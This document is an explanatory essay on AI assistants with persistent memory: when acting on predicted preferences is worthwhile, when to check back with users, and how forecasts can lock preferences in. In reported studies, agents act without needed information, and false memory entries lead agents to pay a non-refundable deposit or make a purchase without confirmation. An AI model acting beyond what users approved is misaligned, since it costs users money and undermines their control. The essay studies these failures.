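A forecast can fail because the system misread the user or because she changed afterwards. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she is vegetarian in June, and diets have a half-life of six months. The chance that she is vegetarian in June and stays vegetarian until December is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The chance that she is vegetarian in December is a little higher, because she might give up the diet and take it up again.

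A user can say in June what she would like in December, but that is also a forecast, and people make such forecasts badly. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), office workers chose a snack for the following week. Those who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even though that day's hunger would have passed by the time the snack arrived.

### From ranking to irreversible action

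How much a wrong prediction matters depends on what the assistant does with it. The table shows five ways the assistant could use a prediction that the user will want a vegetarian birthday dinner.

| Use | Example | If the prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking options | She asks for restaurants, and the vegetarian ones come first. | She scrolls further, or misses a place she would have liked. |
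| Suggesting | In November the assistant proposes a vegetarian restaurant. | She ignores the message. |
| Preparing | It drafts a booking and invitations for her approval. | She discards the drafts, or approves them because they are ready. |
| Acting reversibly | It books a table that she can cancel free of charge. | She has to notice the booking and cancel it. |
| Acting irreversibly | It pays a $200 deposit that the restaurant won't refund. | She loses the money. |

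If a correct action saves the user b and a wrong one costs her c, acting on a prediction that has probability p of being right beats doing nothing when

$$p\,b>(1-p)\,c\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

Suppose a correct booking saves the user $10 worth of effort, and noticing and cancelling a wrong one costs her $5. Booking is then worthwhile only if the probability that it is correct is above 33%. If a wrong booking would also lose her a $200 deposit, the probability must be above 95%. The 40% forecast would justify the free booking but not the one with a deposit. The assistant can also ask her, though answering takes some effort from her too.

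An action is reversible only if the user finds out about it in time. If free cancellation ends the day before a dinner, a booking the user hasn't noticed by then becomes irreversible. Involving other people can also make an action hard to undo. If the assistant has already invited eight friends, undoing the plan means withdrawing their invitations as well as cancelling the table.

### Products that act unasked

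ChatGPT Pulse was an early product of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes a feature that did research each night, based on ChatGPT's memory of the user and the user's chats and feedback, and presented the results as cards the next morning. With access to a calendar, it could also draft a meeting agenda or remind the user to buy a birthday present. Pulse therefore made suggestions and prepared drafts but left the user to act on them.

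Pulse relied mostly on inferred preferences, but it could also anticipate what a user might want. In one example from OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, the system uses a stored memory that a gardener loves tomatoes to research varieties the gardener might want to plant. OpenAI also warned that users might get tips for a project they had already completed. That mistake does little harm on a card that the user can ignore and that disappears after a day. It would do more harm if the system had ordered materials for the project.

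Many of the students who tested Pulse began to find it useful only after they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see, which gave OpenAI a reason to doubt how well prediction alone could work. OpenAI began retiring Pulse in June 2026, as Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) reported, and pointed users to tasks that they set up themselves. It said that proactive features work best when they are "personalized, action-oriented, and steerable by the user". A scheduled task can still involve prediction, such as choosing daily suggestions that might interest the user, but only after she has asked for them.

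OpenAI returned to unrequested help in September with personal assistants called dots. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that they will find ways to help "before you ask". For example, a dot might notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. Predicting that the user wants the refund is fairly safe, since nearly everyone would like $300 back. A dot that rearranges volunteers' shifts, another of OpenAI's examples, needs much more information about what people want.

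A dot can do less when nobody has given it a task. According to help pages quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, it can then read connected sources and save private notes. Its tools can't directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser, and users can't lift these limits with their own rules. However, when the article appeared, users couldn't view or edit a dot's individual memories. A wrong forecast in one of those notes might therefore affect suggestions for months without the user being able to find it.

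Anthropic's Claude Duet also works while the user is away. According to *Introducing Claude Duet* (Anthropic, 2026), Duet sends a short brief each morning, monitors the user's connected apps, and messages her only when something needs her attention. It checks with her before acting on her behalf. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) lists payments, deletions and potentially sensitive messages among the actions that need approval, which payments require every time. Duet may not trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even with the user's approval.

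These limits depend on the type of action, not on the model's confidence in its prediction. That seems wise, because a model can be confidently wrong about what someone wants. But the limits don't cover what Duet leaves out of the morning brief. Leaving out an email is only a form of ranking, yet the user is less likely to notice a wrongly omitted email than a mistaken payment, which she would see on the approval screen.

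Approval requirements also become weaker as companies design products to interrupt people less. OpenAI says dots are now less likely to ask for permission the user has already given, and presents this as an improvement. The change spares the user repeated questions, but it relies on her still wanting what she allowed earlier.

### Predictive shopping

In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considered a more extreme arrangement called predictive shopping, in which a seller uses what it knows about a customer to send her things she hasn't ordered, and charges her for them. He imagined an online bookseller that had learned a customer's tastes over many years. She could return any book for a refund and leave the programme whenever she liked.

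Sunstein assesses predictive shopping by comparing the burden of making decisions with the harm from errors. It looks attractive for paper towels because people's needs are regular and few enjoy the choice. Book purchases are harder to predict, and many readers like choosing books. In his surveys, most people objected to a bookseller enrolling them automatically. He had fewer doubts about schemes that people join by choice.

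The right to return a book doesn't make the purchase fully reversible, because returning it takes effort. Suppose a seller sends a customer a $15 novel she wouldn't have bought, and returning it would take her half an hour. She may well keep it. The seller then records a successful prediction, even though she kept the book only to avoid the effort of returning it. The seller profits from this mistake, so it has little reason to correct it.

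Dots can handle checkout for a user, but OpenAI requires the user to review and approve every purchase. Dots could make predictive shopping much easier, but this requirement prevents them from buying something based on a prediction alone.

### How accurate the predictions are

The best-known test of predicting individuals is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched about 69% of participants' answers. The participants repeated about 81% of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. The widely quoted accuracy of 85% is the first figure divided by the second.

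Much of that accuracy was possible without knowing the individual. Simulations given only people's demographic details scored 71% on the same scale, so the two-hour interview added about 14 points. The simulations also predicted people's behavior in economic games less accurately than their survey answers.

Larger tests followed in 2025. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia and colleagues collected answers to more than 500 questions from 2,058 people so that researchers could build digital twins (simulations of particular individuals). The twins matched about 72% of the answers the researchers had held back, while people matched 82% of their own earlier answers. This seems to confirm the 2024 result.

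The twins did much worse on new material. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people from the same panel and compared the participants' answers with those of their twins on 164 outcomes. The average correlation was about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped the twins capture some differences between people but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

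Predictions can match users' answers at a high rate and still correlate weakly with them. If 80% of passengers prefer window seats, a system that predicts "window" for everyone will be right 80% of the time without using any information about individual passengers. An assistant with persistent memory needs to identify the other 20%, because it could predict the majority preference without memory.

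None of this tests a forecast. In the 2024 study, the simulations tried to match answers that people gave at about the time of their interviews, so they inferred preferences people held at that time. The repeat survey two weeks later measured how consistently people answer, which set a realistic ceiling for the simulations. It was too soon to reveal much lasting change. Suppose a preference has a 20% chance of changing over a year, at a constant rate. The chance that it changes within two weeks is

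$$1-0.8^{2/52}\approx 0.9\%$$

A survey repeated after two weeks would therefore miss nearly all of a change that affects one person in five over a year. A twin made from a January interview will still give January's answers in December. PRISM-X, the two-year follow-up in which people's own old ratings added little, is better evidence about longer periods.

Predicting an answer is also easier than acting on the prediction. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel for 56 simulated users. The agents had to work out more than 2,000 preferences from conversations and records of searches and orders, many of them irrelevant or misleading. The preferences changed between tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, completed 50% of tasks on average with access to the full history. It succeeded on all four attempts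 for only 34% of tasks.

Some of the tasks were "proactive", meaning the agent had to notice that it lacked some information and find it before acting. For example, if a user orders in only when it rains, the agent might have to check the weather. Claude models averaged 27.4 on these tasks and 46.0 on the ordinary ones, and the DeepSeek and GLM families showed similar gaps. The agents often acted without the missing information. The proactive tasks may simply have been harder, because they required both the preference and the missing fact, but an agent that works while its user is away will meet many tasks like them.

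When Chen and colleagues told the agents exactly what each user preferred, Claude models still scored only 51.2%. Many errors came from choosing popular or highly rated options over ones that suited the user. A language model played the users and graded the results, so this score may not carry over to real customers. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic built Duet around, may also do better. Even so, better prediction alone would leave many of these errors uncorrected.

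### Predicting for patients who can't answer

Doctors sometimes have to act on a prediction because the patient is unconscious or can no longer decide. If the patient left no advance directive, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have wanted. A 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in which relatives or other surrogates guessed patients' choices in hypothetical situations. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, and those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand did no better.

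Annette Rid and David Wendler (2014) proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in various situations and find out how the answers vary with characteristics such as age, sex and religion. The predictor would then estimate what a particular patient would most likely choose. Shalowitz and colleagues (2007) had suggested that even a simple rule drawn from survey data could predict patients' choices as accurately as their relatives could.

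Rid and Wendler meant the predictor to inform a discussion between the family and the doctors, so on the scale above it would only suggest. They also hoped it would make the decision easier on relatives. In a review of 40 studies, they found that at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally from having to decide, often for months or years.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) objected that such a prediction is naked statistical evidence. Many people think a court shouldn't convict someone merely because most people like him are guilty, even if the statistics are sound. It may seem similarly wrong to withhold a ventilator because most women of 75 with the patient's religion would refuse one. Other critics argue that respecting a patient's autonomy requires evidence that she would have considered relevant. Her faith might be a reason for her to refuse treatment, but her postcode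 wouldn't be, even if it predicted her choice.

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022) replied that these objections don't justify rejecting the predictor. The patient can't exercise her autonomy now, so doctors have to choose between imperfect guesses. If most patients want above all to receive the treatment they would have chosen, a more accurate guess serves them better, whatever evidence it uses. Relatives also rely on generalisations, and may confuse the patient's wishes with their own.

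Earp and colleagues (2024), including Rid and Wendler, proposed a version that answers part of the criticism. Their personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, would be a language model trained on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts and records of earlier treatment decisions. It could draw on the patient's own values and reasons instead of those of similar people.

The proposal did not include a test of its accuracy, and the digital-twin results are a reason for caution. A language model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it produced the answer, so a convincing account of the patient's reasons could still be wrong. Most of her emails will also be old. She may have joked to a friend at 45 that she would rather die than live in a wheelchair, then used one happily at 70. A model trained on emails from both periods would need some way to determine which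 of her views to reproduce.

Some patients care who decides as well as what the decision is, so even a perfect prediction of the treatment they would have chosen would not give them everything they want. Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked seriously ill and very old patients what should happen if they lost the ability to decide about resuscitation. More than 70% wanted their family and doctor to make the decision, rather than have their own stated preference followed.

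### If the prediction were accurate enough

An assistant's user can usually answer for herself, so the case for acting without her has to be stronger than the case for predicting on behalf of an unconscious patient. One argument is that accuracy is enough:

1. When an assistant acts for a user, all that matters is whether she gets what she would have chosen.
2. A sufficiently accurate prediction gives her this as reliably as asking her would.
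3. Acting on the prediction also saves her the effort of choosing.
4. Therefore, if its prediction is accurate enough, the assistant should act without asking.

The premise about reliability is hard to satisfy for present choices. If the assistant asks what the user wants for lunch, her answer normally settles what she would have chosen, so a prediction can at best equal it. A record of 98% accuracy may also be misleading, because a system that learns from the past is most likely to be wrong when the user's preferences have just changed. The 2% of errors may therefore include most of the cases where asking would have mattered. The premise is more plausible for a dinner six months away, because any answer she gives now is also a guess.

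The premise that only the result matters is even weaker. A neighbour who correctly predicts that you would lend him your car still shouldn't take it without asking, because being willing to agree is different from having agreed.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that choosing can have value beyond its results. People may want their home or a present for their partner to reflect their own taste and thought, even if someone else could choose just as well. If an assistant sends a man's wife the necklace he would have picked, he still hasn't picked it himself. Choosing can also matter because being denied a choice suggests that other people think you can't be trusted with it.

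Some experimental evidence supports this view. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) let participants keep control of a decision or delegate it, and found that on average they gave up money to keep control. Choosing also helps people find out what they want. A user who has to decide where to celebrate her birthday may realise she would rather stay at home this year. If the assistant has already booked a restaurant, she may never consider staying at home.

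But people often prefer not to choose. Degner and Sloan (1992) found that 59% of newly diagnosed cancer patients wanted doctors to make their treatment decisions. Sunstein argues that forcing people to choose when they would rather not is itself paternalistic. Few users would value choosing the same dishwasher tablets every month, and an assistant that made them do so to protect their autonomy would only annoy them.

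This reply defends assistants whose users have chosen to delegate. A user who says "Just order the tablets when we run out" has exercised her authority over the decision, and the assistant's accuracy then determines how well it does the job. But if the assistant only predicts that she would like to delegate, it is making another prediction about what she would agree to, with the same problem as the neighbour's.

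People also misjudge how much they will want to make their own decisions. Degner and Sloan found that 64% of the general public expected to want to select their own treatment if they got cancer, but most actual cancer patients did not want to. A user's decision about whether to delegate can therefore become out of date, like her other preferences.

### How a forecast makes itself true

A forecast can affect the choices that later seem to confirm it. Suppose a user likes Thai and Italian food equally, but three of her first four restaurant meals happen to be Thai. Her assistant estimates that she will choose Thai 75% of the time, so it makes 75% of the restaurants on its lists Thai. She picks a restaurant at random from each list, and the assistant records the meal and updates its estimate.

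Let T be the number of Thai meals among the first n. The chance that the next meal is Thai is T/n, so the expected share after that meal is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{T_{n+1}}{n+1}\,\middle|\,T_n\right]=\frac{T_n+T_n/n}{n+1}=\frac{T_n}{n}$$

On average, the share of Thai meals stays at 75% however many meals she eats. The forecast looks perfectly accurate, although she would choose Thai only half the time from a balanced list. Individual histories vary widely. In this process, known as a Pólya urn, a history that starts with three Thai meals and one Italian has a 27% chance of a long-run Thai share above 90%.

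In this example, the user's tastes never change and the assistant has no incentive to influence her. It offers what it expects her to choose and learns from what she does choose. If it showed only its best guess, it would offer nothing but Thai restaurants, and every meal it recorded would match its forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. They show that a system that keeps retraining on new data can settle on a model that fits the behaviour the system has produced, even though a different model would have given better results. More data of the same kind won't correct this, because the system's predictions have already influenced that data.

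The effect is stronger when the assistant acts instead of making a list. If it books a Thai restaurant for Friday, the user may go because the table is booked and her friends have agreed to come. If the assistant takes the fact that she didn't cancel as proof that she wanted the booking, it will count this as a success. Medical predictions can have the same problem in a more serious form. If doctors withhold treatment because a predictor estimates that the patient would refuse it, and she dies, nobody will learn whether the prediction was wrong.

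Designers can test a forecast about restaurants on choices it didn't influence. The assistant could occasionally show the user a list with equal numbers of Thai and Italian restaurants, and judge its forecast only by her choices from those lists. If she really chose Thai 75% of the time, she would pick it from about 15 of 20 such lists, compared with about ten if she had no preference.

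## When an assistant should check back with the user

Checking back means asking the user whether a stored or predicted preference holds before relying on it. An assistant can often find out what the user wants this way in seconds, whereas testing a forecast on balanced lists takes months. Asking is the obvious remedy for a stale preference, but an assistant may hold hundreds of records, and people use persistent memory partly to avoid repeated questions.

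### The basic rule

Suppose an assistant is about to book a flight for a user who once said she prefers aisle seats. Let p be the chance that this preference is stale, L the loss from acting on a stale preference, and c the loss from asking, which includes the user's time and irritation. Acting without asking has an expected loss of pL. If the user's answer is always right, asking has a loss of only c. The assistant should therefore ask when pL is greater than c.

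If preferences of this kind end at a constant rate λ, the chance that one has gone stale by a time t after the user last confirmed it is 1 − e^(−λt). The time to ask again, t*, is when the two costs are equal:

$$(1-e^{-\lambda t^*})\,L=c\quad\Rightarrow\quad t^*=-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\!\left(1-\frac{c}{L}\right),\qquad L>c$$

If L is no greater than c, asking is never worthwhile, however old the record is.

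Suppose seat preferences have a half-life of two years, and a question takes up 50 cents' worth of the user's attention. On a long flight, the wrong seat costs her $10, 20 times as much as the question, so the assistant should ask once the chance that her preference has changed exceeds 1 in 20, about 54 days after she last confirmed it. On a short flight, the wrong seat costs her only $1, so the assistant can wait two years before asking. A mistake that cost $50 would justify asking after 11 days.

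The rule considers only one occasion, although an answer also helps on later ones. Suppose an assistant orders lunch every week from a preference with the same half-life, a wrong lunch costs twice as much as a question, and the user never notices that the assistant is relying on an old record. The rule again gives two years. But if the assistant asks every T years, the questions cost c/T a year, and the preference is stale for a fraction of about λT/2 of the time. The total cost is lowest when

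$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{52\,\lambda L}}\approx 0.24\text{ years}$$

or about every 86 days. A user who noticed the wrong lunches would correct them herself, so the assistant could ask less often.

The most doubtful assumption is that the user's answer is informative. If a question reveals a stale preference only with probability r, it prevents an expected loss of rpL, so rL replaces L in the formula. With r at one half, the wait before asking about a long flight rises from 54 days to 111, and asking before a short flight is never worthwhile. An assistant should therefore ask less often if the user answers carelessly, though finding out why would be better.

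### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Researchers were weighing whether a system should ask or act long before today's assistants. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It could open her calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted this, or do nothing.

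Horvitz gave each combination of action and goal a utility between 0 and 1. The expected utility of acting is then

$$EU(\text{act})=p\,u(\text{act, wanted})+(1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

Asking and doing nothing have equations of the same form, and the system chooses the option with the highest value. The table applies this, with invented utilities, to an assistant deciding whether to reorder coffee.

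| Option | She wants more coffee | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Order it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask her | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 |

With these numbers, the assistant should do nothing if the chance that she wants coffee is below 25%, order it if above 89%, and ask in between. If she is busy, so that asking is worth 0.1 less in both columns, it should ask only between 38% and 78%. Horvitz also pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting.

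The basic rule is a special case of this comparison, in which a correct action has zero loss, a wrong one has loss L and a question has loss c. The rule omits the option of doing nothing because a user who has asked for a flight needs some kind of seat.

Horvitz also studied when to interrupt. LookOut's users spent longer reading long messages before they were ready for help, so the system waited longer to offer it. If the user ignored the offer, an animated assistant made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user do the rest. An assistant that is unsure about a birthday dinner could similarly suggest three restaurants instead of booking one or asking about the user's diet.

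### Irreversible actions and other people

A single figure for L does not show whether anyone can undo the action. If the user can cancel a booking, the assistant can make it and let her object. When the booking is right, this is less trouble for her than answering a question. For an irreversible action such as paying a deposit, a fixed approval rule like Claude Duet's is safer than the formula, because the assistant's estimate of L may be badly wrong.

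Without such a rule, a false entry in memory can stop an assistant from asking. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a case in which agents received a booking request that involved a $95 non-refundable deposit. With the original memories, DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen models all asked for confirmation. When the researchers added only the assistant's own earlier suggestion to memory, all three went ahead with the booking.

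In another of the paper's cases, the user responded to a suggestion by asking when her passport expired. The memory system LangMem stored the suggestion as her preference, and all four agents later bought an audiobook based on it. These cases illustrate the mistake but don't show how common it is. They also expose a weakness in any rule that measures a preference's age from the user's last confirmation, because a memory system can record a confirmation that never happened.

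The loss L may also fall on someone other than the user. Suppose an assistant orders dinner for eight based on a record that none of the user's friends has an allergy. If a friend has since developed one, L includes the harm to him, and the user may confirm the record because she doesn't know about the allergy. The assistant has to ask the friend, or ask the user to check with him.

### Users who approve without reading

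The formula treats each question in isolation, but a tenth question in an hour is more irritating than the first, and the user is likely to pay less attention to it.

The best figures on this come from permission requests, which agents make far more often than they ask about stored preferences. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests to take a single action. Most of these actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users aren't reading the requests.

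An experiment reported in the same article is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. But the fall in refusals is hard to dismiss, since the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

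If users came to ignore questions about preferences in the same way, the questions would soon become useless. On the long flight, a mistake is 20 times as bad as a question. If the user caught 17% of stale preferences when asked, the assistant should wait about a year before asking. If she caught 5%, asking would never be worthwhile. Each unnecessary question takes a moment to answer and also makes the user less likely to read the next one.

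People seem to review a whole plan more carefully than a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans and 3% of the single actions it presents for approval. Part of this difference arises because plans contain more to disagree with, but it still suggests combining related questions. Before booking a birthday dinner, an assistant could show the date, guests, vegetarian menu and deposit together. It should keep the deposit prominent, since a user can miss one bad item in a long list. If the answer to one question would change the others, the assistant should ask that question first. For example, it should ask whether the user would rather stay at home before asking about a vegetarian menu.

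### What should prompt a question

Four kinds of trigger could prompt an assistant to check back. They affect different parts of the basic rule.

| Trigger | Example | Effect on the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The user last confirmed her seat preference 18 months ago. | The chance of staleness rises slowly. | Many old preferences still hold. |
| Life event | She mentions that she has had a baby. | The chance rises for related records. | Most events leave most preferences alone. |
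| Conflict with a present request | A vegetarian asks for lamb. | The chance rises sharply for one record. | The request may be an exception. |
| Rise in stakes | The restaurant wants a $200 deposit. | The loss rises, but the chance stays the same. | The assistant has to notice what a mistake would cost. |

Elapsed time is the easiest trigger to program, but the worst one to use alone. With a half-life of two years, an 18-month-old seat preference has a 41% chance of having changed, but this doesn't matter until the user flies somewhere. If an assistant messaged the user whenever a record reached a certain age, most of its questions would be wasted. It should instead mark old records as due for a check and ask about each record when it is about to use it.

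An assistant can use a life event to work out which records may be out of date. Most events in the HorizonBench surveys had little effect on preferences, so if a user has a new baby, the assistant has reason to ask about dinner times when she next wants a table, but not to review her whole profile. It also shouldn't respond to news of a bereavement with a series of questions about the user's preferences.

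When a request conflicts with a stored preference, the assistant has a good opportunity to ask about it because the user is already thinking about the subject. The assistant rarely needs to delay the request, though. For example, it can find a restaurant that serves lamb and then ask whether to change its future suggestions. If the user has made a precommitment, however, the assistant has to ask before placing the order.

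Higher stakes can justify asking even when nothing about the user has changed. If she confirmed her seat preference 100 days ago, there is about a 9% chance that it is stale. On the short flight, the expected loss from not asking is 0.18 times the burden of asking, so the assistant should book an aisle seat. On the long flight, it is 1.8 times that burden, so the assistant should ask.

Some doubts are better resolved by checking an outside source than by asking the user. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tested whether models could choose between storing a piece of information, using it once, checking an outside source and asking the user. An assistant should check a restaurant's opening hours, because the user may not know them. It should ask the user what "Make it like last time" refers to if several earlier documents fit the description. It should also ask about a preference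 that someone else reported, for example if the user's husband says that she no longer likes fish.

The test covered four models with three prompts each, on 70 examples. In all 12 combinations of model and prompt, the models recognised the need for an outside check more often than the need to ask the user. Given written rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to check in all 18 cases that required it but chose to ask in only 8 of the 12 cases that required a question. Qwen3.5-9B chose to ask in one of those 12 cases. These numbers are small, and the difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons in only three of the 12 combinations, none of them with a Claude model. The written rules also left out some situations in which the annotators thought a question was necessary.

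A model may also act differently from how it says it would. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 81% when it chose a label to 53% when it had to select a tool, such as one for asking the user. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the switch to tools may not be the only cause. Still, a developer who tested only the labels would overestimate how accurately Sonnet selects tools.

### How to word the question

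Survey researchers have faced the same problem for decades. In yearly interviews, they often remind people of last year's answer before asking about this year. People who aren't reminded tend to report changes that haven't happened, but a reminder may lead them to just agree with their old answer.

Jäckle and Eckman (2016), in *Is that still the same?*, compared question wordings in two British surveys and one German one. After reminding respondents of their earlier answer, interviewers asked "Is that still the case?", "Has that changed?", or a question that offered both possibilities. In the German survey, some respondents got the reminder followed by the original question, and others got the original question with no reminder.

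In the British surveys, "Has that changed?" produced the most reports of change, but many people who said yes then gave the same answer as the year before. In the German survey, the question without a reminder produced the most reports of change, and the reminder followed by the original question produced the second most. Jäckle and Eckman could check some of the German answers against official records of employment and benefits. People whose situation had not changed were more likely to report this correctly if the interviewer reminded them and asked whether it was still the case or had changed. For people whose situation had changed, no wording was clearly better.

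Jäckle and Eckman recommend asking "Is that still the case?" and found no sign that people said yes just to save effort. However, reminding people of a stored answer is risky when that answer is wrong. In *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, Eggs and Jäckle (2015) studied survey respondents who were reminded of an answer about their welfare benefits that they had never given. A large proportion accepted it, especially those with a complicated history of claims.

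These were questions of fact, and answers about taste may be easier to influence. A user can look up whether she receives a benefit, but if she has no firm view about seats, reminding her that she likes the aisle may give her one. An assistant should choose its wording according to which mistake would be worse. "You asked for an aisle seat in March. Is that still right?" is quick to answer and suits a short flight. For an expensive choice, or a preference that the system only inferred, "Where would you like to sit?" is safer, even if the user occasionally gives a different answer for no lasting reason.

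A question can make a doubtful preference hard to reject by treating it as settled, as in "Since you're vegetarian, shall I look for somewhere without meat?" After the request for lamb, a better question would be, "Is this just for tonight, or should I stop suggesting vegetarian places?" This wording doesn't favour either answer, and it distinguishes a one-time exception from a lasting change. If the assistant first suggested the preference, it shouldn't tell the user that she asked for it.

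### Which question to ask first

An assistant that has several doubtful records can learn about more than one from a single answer, because preferences tend to go together. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, used this fact to choose questions for new users. Their method, CAPE, first learns from many complete profiles which preferences occur together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often also want worked examples. It represents what a user's preferences have in common by a hidden variable z, and asks the question c whose answer v should reduce uncertainty about z the most:

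$$I(v_c;z\mid\mathcal H)=\mathbb H[z\mid\mathcal H]-\mathbb E_v\,\mathbb H[z\mid\mathcal H,(c,v)]$$

Here 𝓗 is the list of questions and answers so far, and ℍ measures uncertainty.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new baby has changed how a user likes to go out, which is one bit of uncertainty. The chance that she wants dinner early is 90% if her preferences have changed and 10% if they haven't. For a quiet table, the chances are 60% and 40%. Asking about dinner time would remove 0.53 bits of the uncertainty on average, while asking about noise would remove only 0.03. The assistant should ask about dinner time and use the answer to revise its estimate of whether she wants a quiet table.

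Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on simulated users who wanted help with medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems. Each user cared about only two to four aspects of the response on average, and CAPE could ask five questions. The resulting responses matched the user's preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. When a user's answer was different, CAPE also changed its next question 39 to 62% of the time, compared with 0 to 28%.

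Most of the gain came from knowing which preferences go together. Choosing questions adaptively saved about one more question per conversation. Asking without such a method can make answers worse. In PrefDisco, the benchmark that supplied the problems, 29% of leading models' attempts to ask about preferences led to an answer that fit the user worse than a generic one.

CAPE was tested on simulated users who answered truthfully and whose preferences stayed the same, so the test provides little evidence about stale records. The method also chooses questions by how much the answers would reveal, regardless of how much harm a mistake could do. A peanut allergy is unrelated to most other preferences, so CAPE might never ask about it. An assistant would need to consider both how much an answer would reveal and how much harm a mistake could do.

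### Whether agents learn how a user wants to be asked

People also differ in how often they want an assistant to ask, and this preference can change like any other. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a test of whether agents learn this preference. The test covers 14 interaction preferences, which concern how an assistant behaves rather than what it recommends. For example, one user might want it to ask before every draft or change to a record, another only before key changes and messages to other people, and a third might want to hear about everything afterwards. When details are missing, the assistant can guess them, ask for them all together, or ask one at a time.

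Asking the user about everything isn't a safe default. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by He and colleagues (2025) in which approving each of an agent's actions took people more effort without increasing their trust. In another, by Zhang and colleagues (2026), people trusted an agent more when it held back only sensitive messages for approval than when it asked about every message.

MemPABench has four simulated users, based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, with names and workplaces changed. Each user has separate preferences for work and personal life, giving 28 settings per user. An agent helps each user through 99 sessions over four simulated months. The users never name the setting they want, so the agent has to learn it from their reactions. In five sessions, something goes wrong and the user changes one preference. For instance,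 after a message goes out too early, a user might want to approve similar messages in future.

The researchers tested four memory systems with four models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Three of the systems retrieve records similar to the user's message, and the fourth keeps a file of notes that the model reads in full. The table shows percentages averaged across the four models. The last row covers agents that were told the right setting, and the figure in its first column is an average of the paper's results for individual users.

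| Memory | Correct setting | Correct for both work and personal life, where they differ | Correct both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| Simple retrieval of messages | 49.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 19.9 | 10.8 |
| File of notes | 59.2 | 14.4 | 25.4 |
| Told the setting | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

Random choices would be right 45.2% of the time, so the agents learned almost nothing about how to behave from four months of experience with a retrieval system. Agents with a file of notes scored 9.6 points higher than agents with no memory (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6) and were better at following changes, but the notes made them worse at separating work from personal life. One user asked in a personal session to deal with one task at a time. The agent saved this as a general rule, and with three of the four models it applied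 the rule at work, where the user wanted related topics handled together.

When the retrieval systems failed, they had usually stored the preference but not found it. In a sample of tests, a relevant preference reached the model in 7 of 334 cases with retrieval, compared with 60 of 111 with the file. In one case, a user had objected to an unrequested reminder. Simple retrieval later found the reminder but not the objection, and the agent sent another reminder. HorizonBench showed the same weakness in searching for text similar to the request.

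The test has only four users, 18 pairs of preferences that differ between work and personal life, and 20 preferences that change, so the last two columns are less certain than the first. The same model played the users and scored the agents' behaviour, although a second model's scores largely matched. The retrieval systems searched using only the user's latest message. A system that also searched for past complaints before deciding whether to ask might do better.

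An assistant can find the right preference and still fail to follow it. Agents often asked too few questions and acted on their own assumptions, even after they had selected the right setting and knew that the user wanted them to ask for missing details.

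## Whether durable memory hinders people from changing

Ignoring a stored preference mostly wastes the user's time, but an assistant that follows an old preference for years might make it harder or less likely for the user to change as a person. The result would be preference lock-in, where a user's earlier preferences persist because a system keeps acting on them.

Preference lock-in means that a user would have changed, or changed sooner, if the same assistant had kept no record. A stale record isn't enough to show lock-in. If a shy user has become sociable and her assistant still plans quiet evenings for her, the record is wrong, but she has changed anyway. Lock-in isn't always bad. An assistant that helps an ex-smoker stay off cigarettes also makes him less likely to change, and he would be glad of that.

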